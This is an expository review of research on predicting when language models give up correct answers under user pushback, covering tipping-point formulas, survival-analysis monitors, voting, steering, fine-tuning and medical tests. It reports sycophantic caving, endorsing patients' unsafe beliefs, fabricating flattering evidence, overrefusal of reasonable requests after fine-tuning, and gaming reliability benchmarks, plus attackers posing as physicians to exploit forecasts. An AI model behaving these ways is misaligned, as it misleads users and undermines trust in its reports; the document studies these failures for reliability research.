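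The prediction was right in 16 of 18 cases. Always predicting "immediately" would have been right in 13, so the coin toss that Johnson and Huo use as the baseline in their significance tests is too weak. A forecaster with a 72% chance of being right each time, the same rate as the constant prediction, would get at least 16 of 18 right about 9% of the time. The test is also weak evidence about n* itself, because a formula can separate "immediately" from "later" without correctly predicting whether the switch will come after three sentences or thirty.

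In May, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added a seventh model, Pythia-12B, and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21, which equals the earlier result plus three successes. All seven are base models, so none had the training that teaches a chatbot how to respond to an unhappy user. The only ordinary factual question, about the capital of France, served as a control. Between the early and late layers, the measure of how far the model leaned towards the bad answer grew more than 300-fold for the loaded questions and 25-fold for the control. Neither paper tested what happens when a user disputes a plain fact such as the capital of France.

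In July 2026 the same pair extended the derivation from one layer to any number. According to Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, the output switches when the prompt's share of the internal state falls to

B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

In the worked example the threshold is 0.038/0.181, or 21%. The prompt's share in the single head is 41% after one copy of B, 26% after two and 19% after three, so it falls below the threshold at the third copy, as before. Each additional layer adds some of the prompt back in, which delays the switch, although the delay levels off as more are added.

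This is an improvement, but the derivation still assumes one head per layer and leaves out the learned matrices, the feed-forward networks and the rescaling of states between layers. Huo and Johnson also removed the feed-forward networks and the rescaling from GPT-2 and found that it still fell into repetition, so attention alone can produce a switch of some kind. The evidence from complete models is still the same 19 out of 21. Huo and Johnson write that their earlier one-head picture had "massive over-simplifications" and that the theory covers only one class of failures.

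The May paper also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from the real chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, using messages that other researchers had already labelled. The share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation was the strongest predictor of an undesirable reply (odds ratio 4.7), followed by an undesirable message from the user just before it (2.7). The number of previous turns had no detectable effect (1.04), which is evidence against the idea that length alone makes a model more likely to give undesirable replies.

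This result is weaker evidence for the formula because the analysis used only the labels on the messages, not vectors. Johnson and Huo argue that no competing account predicts this order of importance. But if some conversations concerned a delusion throughout and others never touched on one, the share of earlier undesirable content would predict the next reply well even if no message influenced any later one. That explanation has more difficulty accounting for why undesirable replies clustered within single conversations more than in shuffled versions of the same conversations, although the correlation between successive replies was only 0.09. Johnson and Huo present the result as confirming a prediction they had posted in April 2025, but the main text of that paper discusses only single replies.

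### How evidence adds up in a prompt

Bayes' rule offers another way to calculate a turning point, without any claim about individual attention heads. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each example in a prompt as evidence for a certain way of behaving. If examples were independent pieces of evidence, each would add the same amount to the log-odds of that behaviour. In practice later examples add less, so they use a power of the number of examples, N:

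log-odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α describes how quickly additional examples lose their force. Converting log-odds to probabilities gives an S-shaped curve. With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, it looks like this:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
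| 25 | −1 | 27% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

or 6² = 36 examples in this case. Steering the model's activations shifts the log-odds by a constant amount in proportion to its strength. A shift of +2 would bring the crossing point down to 4² = 16 examples. This shows how a gradual build-up can produce an apparently sudden change. The first 16 examples move the probability by 12 percentage points, and the next 20 move it by 38.

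Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They showed the model up to 128 answers in the style of a persona, such as someone who believes life has no meaning, and then asked whether it would say certain statements. In a separate task, the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences about finance, and the model had to learn the new labels. In the five main persona tasks, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones on held-out data. The correlation for the predicted crossing points was 0.97.

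The team tested the equation on steering strengths left out of the fit, but the fit had already used the same persona at other strengths. The test therefore shows that the equation predicts well between the strengths used to fit it. It does not show that the crossing point for a new persona can be calculated without first measuring its b, γ and α. The team also fitted the equation to averages, and reports that it describes averages better than raw responses. A crossing point of 36 therefore means that about half of all answers will have changed by then, without identifying which ones.

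The experiments also did not include a fact or a user who disputes it. One could treat each objection as an example and N as the number of objections so far, but all the examples in Bigelow and colleagues' prompts pointed the same way. In an argument, a model that holds firm defends the right answer after every objection, so evidence accumulates on both sides. These defences would probably have some effect, since Kumaran and colleagues found that seeing its earlier answer makes a model more confident in it. If the model gives in, its concession adds to the evidence for the false answer. An equation for pushback would probably need to count the user's statements and the model's separately.

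### The risk at each round

Survival analysis makes no assumptions about the network. Medical statisticians use it to study how long patients live after a treatment, and it works equally well for the number of objections a correct answer survives. Its central quantity is the hazard, the probability of failing in a given round among cases that have not failed yet. If a model answers 100 questions correctly, then abandons 20 of those answers in round 1 and 8 of the remaining 80 in round 2, the hazard is 20% in round 1 and 10% in round 2. The share that survives both rounds is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

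Some answers will not have failed by the time the experiment ends. Statisticians call these cases censored, because we know only that any failure would have come later. Leaving them out, or counting them as failures in the last round, would make the model look more fragile than it is. Survival methods treat them as answers that lasted at least until the end of the experiment.

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) applied this to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. After a correct first answer, a scripted user sent up to eight challenges, including "Are you sure?", a claim to be an expert, an insult and a false "I completely agree" followed by a wrong answer. The researchers recorded when each model first gave a wrong answer, so the study measures caving directly. The data cover 36,951 turns.

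The predictors were the model's identity, the subject, the difficulty, the length of the user's message and several measures of "drift". Drift is one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors that a separate program produces from two pieces of text. An abrupt change from one user message to the next was associated with the greatest risk. For GPT-4o the estimated hazard ratio was about 4.7, and in a statistical model of survival time instead of hazard, answers lasted an estimated 15% as long. Total drift since the start of the conversation appeared to be protective, with survival times 1.4 to 2.6 times as long.

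Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually, but there are simpler explanations. The challenges came from eight fixed templates, so a large drift between two messages mostly reflects which template followed which. Drift may be a proxy for the kind of objection, and only some of the templates name a wrong answer.

The protective effect of total drift could also be an artifact of how drift is totalled. If the total stops when an answer fails, answers that last eight rounds will have higher totals than those that fail in round 2 because they had more time to accumulate drift. One of the statistical models avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same round, and it also linked total drift to lower risk. Yet elsewhere in the paper, the quarter of conversations with the most total drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with about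 8 for the low-risk group. Adjusting for other variables can change the sign of an effect, but Li and colleagues do not reconcile the two findings.

The forecasts were tested on the 20% of conversations that had been set aside. The best forecasting models had a C-index of 0.874, meaning that when two conversations were compared, they assigned the higher risk to the one that failed sooner about 87% of the time. Part of this success must come from information about which language model was answering, since language models differ so much in how readily they give in. The same nine language models and the same templates appeared in the training data, so this tests the forecasts on new conversations but not on new kinds of pressure.

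One version of the forecast had a Brier score of 0.265 in round 4 and 0.000 in round 8, which suggests that something else helped. A perfect score would mean knowing for certain which conversations had failed by the end. It seems more likely that surviving conversations dropped out of the calculation in round 8, or that the predictors included information about how long each conversation had lasted. The second explanation is plausible because this version's drift measures summarized whole conversations.

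Li and colleagues then turned the forecast into a monitor. At each round t it estimates the risk of failure in the next two rounds:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t)

where S(t) is the predicted probability of surviving past round t. If S(3) is 0.70 and S(5) is 0.49, the risk after round 3 is 30%. The monitor raises an alert when the risk passes a threshold chosen on the training data.

In a test on 140 conversations, 88 failed. The monitor warned before 76% of the failures, on average 2.3 rounds ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. These rates imply that about 87% of the conversations with warnings went on to fail (roughly 67 of 77), compared with 63% of all conversations. A plain threshold on drift did worse, warning before 62% of the failures and raising false alarms in 32% of the conversations that did not fail.

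This is one of the better published forecasts of caving if the monitor used only information from the rounds so far, but the description of the predictors leaves that unclear. The test was also retrospective, so it cannot show whether acting on a warning would have kept the model from abandoning its answer.

### What persistence does

An experiment with many objections can give the false impression that pressure builds over a conversation. Suppose the hazard, which is the chance that a model gives in on a turn if it hasn't already, stays at 5%. The model gives in within 5 turns in 23% of conversations and within 25 turns in 72%, although the twenty-fifth objection is no more effective than the first. To show that persistence weakens a model, researchers have to report the hazard at each turn as well as the total share of conversations in which the model gives in.

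Researchers from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University presented a study at the language-AI conference EMNLP in late 2026. *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), an article from the technology podcast network TWiT, reports their finding that enough pushing can get a chatbot to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. A preprint by the Cincinnati researcher Tianyu Jiang and colleagues at Texas A&M used another AI as a persistent, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. The chatbot had given way in more conversations by the later checkpoints, but this would happen even if it had the same chance of giving way at every turn. The university said that AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

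The same article describes a small test of GPT-6 that also uses the Canberra question. The presenter, Mikah Sargent, asked for the capital of Australia, then wrote "Are you sure?", then "I'm pretty sure it's Sydney", and finally demanded that the chatbot admit he was right. It kept answering Canberra, and it also kept its answer through three pushes on whether 51 is a prime number. Six successes are encouraging but not much evidence, since a model with a 10% chance of changing its answer at each push would get through all six more than half the time.

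GPT-6 softened its answer to a question of judgement without reversing it. Sargent described a quarrel between two friends and asked who was more in the wrong. After two pushes that added no facts, the verdict went from firm to "only slightly". If the change in wording reflects a change in the underlying preference, the model had moved towards its crossing point without reaching it, and a count of changed answers would miss that movement.

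*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) measures how often 17 models change position under repeated pressure. Larger models and those trained to reason resisted better, while alignment training made models less resistant. Instructing a model to adopt a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates. *Truth Decay* (2025) reports that factual accuracy declines progressively over several turns, which a test with a single challenge would miss.

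Long conversations can also go wrong without user pressure. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), a later paper led by Laban, studied users who reveal a task bit by bit. In one example, a simulated user gave Llama 3.1 8B a calorie problem in six parts. The model invented four irrelevant pastries in its first reply, kept revising its own assumptions, and finally answered only half of the question. Li and colleagues summarise the paper's main finding as follows: models become more inconsistent and variable because they commit themselves too early and then rely on their own mistakes. A forecaster therefore has to allow for variation unrelated to whether the user objects.

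The turning point can be hard to identify even afterwards. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes models that acknowledge a correction but still answer from the interpretation they were supposed to discard. Likewise, a model arguing with a user may apologise in one round and change its answer in another.

### Users who react

In Li and colleagues' experiments, a scripted user sends the next challenge regardless of the model's reply. A real user may stop objecting after a good explanation or press harder after an apology. With a real user, the pressure in round 5 therefore depends on the replies in rounds 1 to 4, so a forecaster in round 1 has to predict the user as well as the model.

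Having another AI play the user makes the exchange more natural, but the simulated user may not keep up the pressure. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models' beliefs change over many turns, found that its simulated users became more agreeable as conversations went on and drifted from the position they were supposed to take. They needed firmer reminders after the third turn. Without such reminders, a model might appear to withstand 25 turns of pressure partly because the pressure had faded.

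A chatbot's history with a user may also matter. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes research in which chatbots that stored details about a user became more likely to agree with that user or mirror their views. A chatbot could therefore yield more readily to one user than to another who sends the same objections.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a conversation between a user and a chatbot. The user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to their current belief, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. With probability π, the chatbot gives whatever evidence will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, inventing it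 if necessary. Otherwise, it reports a true piece of evidence chosen at random. The user then updates their belief by Bayes' rule, unaware that the chatbot flatters.

The team ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot but happened in half of the conversations when π was 1. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention.

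The simulation shows how feedback affects whether a conversation's outcome can be predicted. At π = 0.8, ten sample conversations with identical settings split into two groups, with some users becoming convinced of the truth and others of the falsehood. At π = 1, the first opinion the user voices decides the outcome, so a forecaster can do no better than chance before that message but can predict the outcome easily after it. The simulation models the user's beliefs, and its chatbot has no knowledge of its own to abandon, so it can't be used to predict when a real model would give in to the user.

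## What would prediction do for reliability?

The simplest safeguard against an unreliable answer is to ask again. Suppose a model answers a question five times, and each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. At least three of the five will be wrong about 16% of the time, so taking the majority answer nearly halves the error rate. But if the model fails on the same 30% of questions every time, all five answers to those questions will be wrong, and the error rate will stay at 30%.

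Voting across several attempts works well when the attempts make different errors. It raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the gain to different attempts going wrong in different places. Pressure from a user tends to make the attempts share the same error. If the user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, nearly every wrong vote will be for Sydney.

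Voting can even do harm. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, GPT-5.5 dropped its first answer 84% of the time when told that a new source disagreed. If each reply independently had that chance, a majority of five would drop the answer 97% of the time. Voting also helps little when a model usually caves on some questions and rarely on others. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of caving on a quarter of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest, for an average of 30%. A majority vote of five lowers the average only to 25%, because it nearly eliminates caving on the safer questions but makes it almost certain on the others.

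When the objection is strong, failures seem to repeat across replays of the same conversation rather than occur independently. Huang and Zhang found that a contrary opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's switch rate by 92 points on the moral stories it was least sure of, so almost every replay of those stories must have ended the same way. On the stories where its verdict never varied, the rise averaged 17.5 points. That could mean that the model nearly always switches on about a sixth of those stories, or that it occasionally switches on all of them. Most other experiments ran each challenged conversation only once, so they can't show whether failures repeat.

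Polling different models has a similar weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models without pressure. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones do, so the problem may grow as models improve.

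A better use of repetition would be to ask the model the original question again in a new conversation, without the user's objection. A developer who did this would usually get the answer Canberra back. But the model would no longer have access to whatever the user knew, and it would lose the chance to catch a mistake it might have found by reviewing its first answer.

### The price of acting on a forecast

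A forecast would let a developer save such checks for the answers most at risk. The best one that Lee built for Qwen3 4B, from its confidence and its internal state before the challenge, had an AUROC of 0.841. The model caved on 13.6% of its right answers. Suppose that it gives 1,000 right answers and a user disputes them all. If the risk scores follow the standard pair of equally wide bell curves, a threshold that flags 20% of the answers that hold will flag about 72% of those that cave:

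| | Caves | Holds |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 97 | 173 |
| Not flagged | 39 | 691 |

These figures are illustrative because Lee reported the AUROC but not the results at this threshold. A reviewer would check 270 answers to catch 97 errors, or about 2.8 checks per error. Checking 270 at random would catch 37.

On average, these checks are worthwhile if catching a false answer is worth the effort of more than 2.8 checks. But some flagged answers are much riskier than others. An answer at the threshold has only about a 16% chance of caving, so checking it is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than six checks. Also checking the other 730 answers would catch the last 39 caves, at about 19 checks each. A pharmacist might reasonably check every answer about a dose, but answers to a pub quiz wouldn't justify having a person check them. If the check is automatic, such as a search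 in a reference work, the 173 false alarms may waste very little effort.

The example is easier than practice in one respect, because it starts with answers known to be right. Qwen3 4B got about a third of Lee's questions wrong, and its low-confidence answers presumably include many of these errors. A flag based on low confidence will therefore often mark an answer that the user is right to dispute. A reviewer who can look up the truth will handle both right and wrong answers, but a program that blocks any change to a flagged answer will also block corrections.

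### When an objection improves accuracy

Lee worked out when the corrections outweigh the caves. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the cave rate and c the correction rate. An objection to every answer changes accuracy by

(1 − a) × c − a × k

The first term is what the model gains by correcting wrong answers, and the second is what it loses by abandoning right ones. The sum is positive when a is below the break-even accuracy, c/(c + k). With 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3 4B was right 66.0% of the time at first, then corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. It gained 0.340 × 43.2, or 14.7 points, and lost 0.660 × 13.6, or 9.0 points, for a net gain of 5.7 points. Its break-even accuracy was 43.2/56.8, or 76%.

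Cutting the replies off at 96 tokens reversed the result:

| Model, questions and longest reply | Right at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU, 96 tokens | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU, 1,024 tokens | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU, 96 tokens | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 63% | −2.6 points |
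| Qwen3 8B, MMLU, 1,024 tokens | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC science questions, 1,024 tokens | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74% | −1.2 points |

The smaller Qwen model caved more often when it had more room to reply, but its correction rate rose by much more. A test that reported only the cave rate would have ranked the short replies as safer. Both gains in the table are statistically distinguishable from zero, but of the three losses, only the 2.6 points for Qwen3 8B are. An interrupted reply is also risky in itself. Even at the 1,024-token limit, Qwen3 4B caved on 38.7% of right answers when its reply was cut off and on 12.4% when it finished.

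The rule is arithmetic, so it always fits the data that supplied its three numbers. It becomes a forecast when a developer measures c and k on one set of questions and applies them to another, and the rates may not carry over. Lee's bare expression of doubt can prompt a model to check its work but offers no wrong answer to adopt. In Jittham's hotel-review test, the user instead asserted the opposite verdict, and caves outnumbered corrections by about three to one.

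### Steering away from caving

The obvious next step is to keep the corrections and stop the caves. Lee tried to do this by steering the model's activations away from caving and towards holding. In Qwen3 4B this reduced the cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same. The arithmetic explains why. If about two-thirds of the first answers were right, as in Lee's other runs, caving had been costing about 4 points and correction had been earning nearly 5. Steering removed almost all of both. (For reasons of cost, Lee read these answers without letting the model reason first, and the trade-off might be milder with full replies.)

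Lee then steered the model to keep its first answer only when a second predictor, called a gate, estimated that the answer was right. In some versions, Lee also steered the model to change its answer otherwise. The best gate raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy by 0.4 points, while a perfect gate, which Lee simulated by using the correct answers to decide when to steer, raised it by 6.9 points.

The gates had AUROCs of up to 0.81, but they probably fail where they are most needed. The right answers the model is most likely to abandon are those it holds with little confidence, and these are hard to tell from wrong ones. A gate can easily identify a right answer the model holds with high confidence, but the model would have kept that answer anyway. Simple instructions did no better. Telling Qwen3 4B not to change its answer without a reason lowered its cave rate from 7.9% to 7.3%, too little to distinguish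 from chance.

### Training a model to hold its ground

Fine-tuning can produce much larger changes. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on illogical requests, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand name for the same drug. GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models complied with all 50 requests, although earlier tests had shown that they could match the drugs' brand and generic names. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On requests about cancer drugs absent from the training data, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and Llama's from 30 to 99.

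The team also tested 20 reasonable requests. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause excessive refusal, because the models explained their refusals and scored almost as well as before on ten general and medical benchmarks. But refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests seems a serious drawback, even if 20 requests are too few to measure the rate precisely. The benchmarks wouldn't reveal this problem, because their exam questions contain no user claims or requests to accept or reject. The study put the false premise in the first message, so it measured sycophancy but not caving.

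*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses pairs of prompts, a plain question and the same question with a statement that the user prefers a particular wrong answer. The model learns to respond to the second prompt as it did to the first. One advantage is that the training targets come from the current model rather than an older, weaker one. The evaluation measures how often the model picks a suggested answer and how accurately it answers plain questions. Neither measure covers cases where a user correctly disputes a wrong answer, so a model that has learned to ignore every suggestion could do well on both.

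Training a model to hold firm could teach it to dismiss objections without checking them. In an example from *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), the question is whether the Golden State Warriors, a basketball team, are from San Francisco. Someone argues, accurately, that the team began in Philadelphia, moved to San Francisco in 1962 and later changed its name. The model is trained to keep the answer "Yes" and dismiss the argument as "strategic repetition", although the argument repeats nothing.

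Presenting the objection differently may preserve more corrections. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compared rebutting a model in conversation with having it judge both answers side by side. It measured the benefit by subtracting the rate at which models abandoned right answers from the rate at which they abandoned wrong ones. Side-by-side judging scored highest, at 24.6 points. A casual, confident rebuttal changed 84.5% of answers but scored only 17.1. A chatbot could apply this by passing the disputed answer and the user's alternative to a fresh copy of the model, without revealing which came from the user.

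### Medical advice under pressure

In medicine, a model that gives up correct answers too easily could do harm, because a patient who doubts a correct warning is often the person least able to tell that the retraction is wrong. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged each answer from ten models with four increasingly forceful objections. On questions asking whether a research abstract supported a claim ("yes", "no" or "maybe"), GPT-5 had abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones by the fourth objection.

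Lee's rule suggests that GPT-5's accuracy would fall from an initial 70.9% to about 28%, even if every wrong answer it abandoned became right and no answer changed back. Kim and colleagues give the example of a patient who says "But I feel fine, it's probably nothing" about an abnormal result. If models drop correct findings more readily than incorrect ones, such a patient is more likely to lose an accurate warning than to overturn a false reassurance.

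The difference between right and wrong answers may have a less alarming explanation. Models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it, and hedges are hard to dispute. If "maybe" was often the wrong answer, that alone would make wrong answers survive more objections. The Claude models did worst on open-ended diagnoses, with Haiku 4.5 keeping only 4.7% of its first answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 94.2%. These rankings may not be a fair comparison, because the researchers limited Claude's replies to 300 tokens and left the other developers' default limits in place. Lee's results suggest that such a limit could change how a model is rated.

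Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, such as that a serious symptom needs no care. The models endorsed the belief in 5.9% of first replies and in 58.5% of replies after the patient appealed to personal experience. The rate fell to 39.0% when the patient then cited friends and family, mostly because the replies became noncommittal, and rose to 75.7% after a final demand for agreement. Instructions to resist sycophancy reduced unsafe agreement over the whole conversation from 58.0% to 43.9%, but 77.8% of conversations still contained at least one unsafe reply.

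Extra reasoning doesn't help every model. It delayed the first unsafe reply by an average of 1.8 turns in GPT-OSS 20B, but made it come 0.4 turns earlier in Phi-4 Mini. The patient is always wrong in Joy and Farhan's conversations, so a model that ignored every patient would get a perfect score.

Some models can resist user pressure, at least in a narrow setting. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated patients pressed for inappropriate emergency care, and two models followed the guidelines in every encounter. Scores on ordinary medical exams were not enough to predict how a model would behave under this pressure, so a hospital choosing a chatbot would have to test it with insistent patients.

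### Different firmness for doctors and patients

Guo and colleagues argue that a physician's assistant should give way more easily than a tool for patients, because physicians can supply expert corrections. The break-even rule can make this argument more precise. Lee disputed every answer, but real users choose which ones to dispute, so the relevant measure is the model's accuracy on disputed answers, which may be very different from its overall accuracy.

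Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and has Qwen3 4B's rates, correcting 43.2% of disputed wrong answers and caving on 13.6% of disputed right ones. A physician disputes half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. A patient who can't tell them apart disputes 20% of each. (The numbers of disputes are invented.)

| | Right answers disputed | Wrong answers disputed | Caves | Corrections |
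|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 45 | 50 | 6 | 22 |
| Patient | 180 | 20 | 24 | 9 |

The same model gains about 15 right answers when the physician objects and loses about 16 when the patient does. Making it less willing to change its answers would help the patient but could keep it from accepting the physician's useful corrections. A patient may still have information that the model lacks, such as an allergy, and the model has to accept those facts even if it resists expressions of doubt.

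Giving way to a user is only useful if the model can recognise good suggestions. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on clinical questions in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. Models first saw only a wrong diagnosis and could answer "none of the above". Many models that declined it then adopted a new suggestion at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong, up to 50% of the time. If such a model agrees with a physician's diagnosis, its agreement is almost no evidence that the diagnosis is right.

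GPT-5.2 also had more trouble continuing to reject every option than sticking with a right answer. On difficult cases from medical journals, its accuracy fell by 2.3 points when the options arrived one at a time instead of all together. When none of the options was correct, the share of cases in which it rejected them all fell by 29.5 points with the same change. Developers whose product relies on the model to say that it doesn't know therefore need to test separately whether the model keeps saying so.

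### Exploiting a known weakness

A tool that treats physicians differently gives other users a reason to claim to be physicians. Guo and colleagues found that quoting an expert generally made models switch answers more often, and they warn that someone could use their results about authority and uncertainty as a guide to manipulating a model. The more accurately a forecast identifies the answers a model is likely to abandon, the more it would help both developers deciding where to add checks and attackers choosing which answers to challenge.

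Some defences are simple. A hospital can identify physicians by their staff logins, so the model need not rely on a claim typed into the chat. A developer can keep the risk scores private, although attackers could still estimate the risks by asking the same question many times and checking whether the answers vary, as Guo and colleagues did without access to logits. Outside checks, such as looking up a drug interaction before the program displays a changed answer, would still help even if the attacker knew everything about the forecast.

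Developers can also exploit a known pattern to improve test scores. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. For example, a model trained to resist the five standard wordings of "Are you sure?" might have a very low cave rate on a public test but still cave as often as before when users word the question differently.

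### Predictability as a part of reliability

Engineers in fields such as aviation have long distinguished how often a system fails from whether its failures are predictable. Rabanser and colleagues apply this distinction to AI agents and divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They argue that people should prefer a system whose failures they can anticipate, even if it fails more often than one whose rare failures come without warning.

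A study of 15 models released over about two years found only small improvements in overall reliability, although accuracy had risen quickly. The agents had become better calibrated. Their confidence also generally separated successes from failures better than before on customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks, where it did so less well for some of the newest models.

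Rabanser and colleagues' measure of predictability only partly fits pushback. They asked each agent for its confidence after it had finished a task, so a good score would not mean that anyone could have forecast the failure beforehand. An external forecast like Lee's wouldn't count towards the score. A predictable model is also not necessarily a good one, since a model that gives in to pushback every time is consistent and easy to forecast. The researchers accept that high reliability scores don't guarantee safe or beneficial behaviour.

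How much predictability matters depends on whether someone checks the answer before acting on it. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant for someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable where nobody does. Pushback complicates this because the reviewer is often the person applying the pressure, and a mistaken reviewer can push the model from a right answer to a wrong one and then approve it.

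Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add two dimensions, recoverability and governability. They also count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or refers the case to a person. By that definition, a model may have behaved reliably if it responds to an objection by saying it is no longer sure and sending the user to a pharmacist, although some studies of pushback would record this as a withdrawn answer. They count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, so the Warriors response would fail even though "Yes" was correct.

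Pan and colleagues hold that a claim about reliability must state what counts as a failure, the conditions of use and the evidence. By this standard, "Qwen3 4B caves 13.6% of the time" is too vague. The full claim would specify that the model answered multiple-choice exam questions, faced one particular objection, had up to 1,024 tokens for each reply and ran on a laptop in compressed form. Changing any of these conditions could change the rate.

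### When retraining makes a forecast obsolete

Pan and colleagues add that such evidence becomes out of date when the model, its tools or its source documents change. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) gives an example in which one AI agent holds money and another tries to persuade it to give some away. Qwen3 8B originally conceded 12.4% of its money, but conceded 83.5% after fine-tuning on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant persuades someone else. The training was meant to make the model more persuasive, and contained almost no examples of an assistant declining a request. A developer who relied on the earlier measurements would have greatly underestimated how much the fine-tuned model would concede.

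There is little reason to expect forecasts of when a model will abandon a fact to stay accurate longer than forecasts of when it will concede money, although the two behaviors differ. Yao and colleagues found that a model's tendency to drop an answer rose and fell between successive training stages. Probes are especially likely to fail after retraining, which can change what a direction in the activations represents. Even a forecast based on confidence needs new thresholds if training makes the model more confident but no less likely to cave. Many companies use a chatbot through a developer's service and may not learn of an update until their users notice a difference.

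The remedy is to repeat the test after every change, which takes fewer answers for a rate than for a forecast. Testing 500 right answers would measure a cave rate of 13.6% to within about three percentage points. But it would produce only about 68 caves, not many more than the 58 in the OLMo 2 run that was too small to show whether hidden states improved the forecast. A developer could therefore discover quickly that an update had made the model cave more often, but would need a much larger test to find out whether the old forecast still identified which answers to check.
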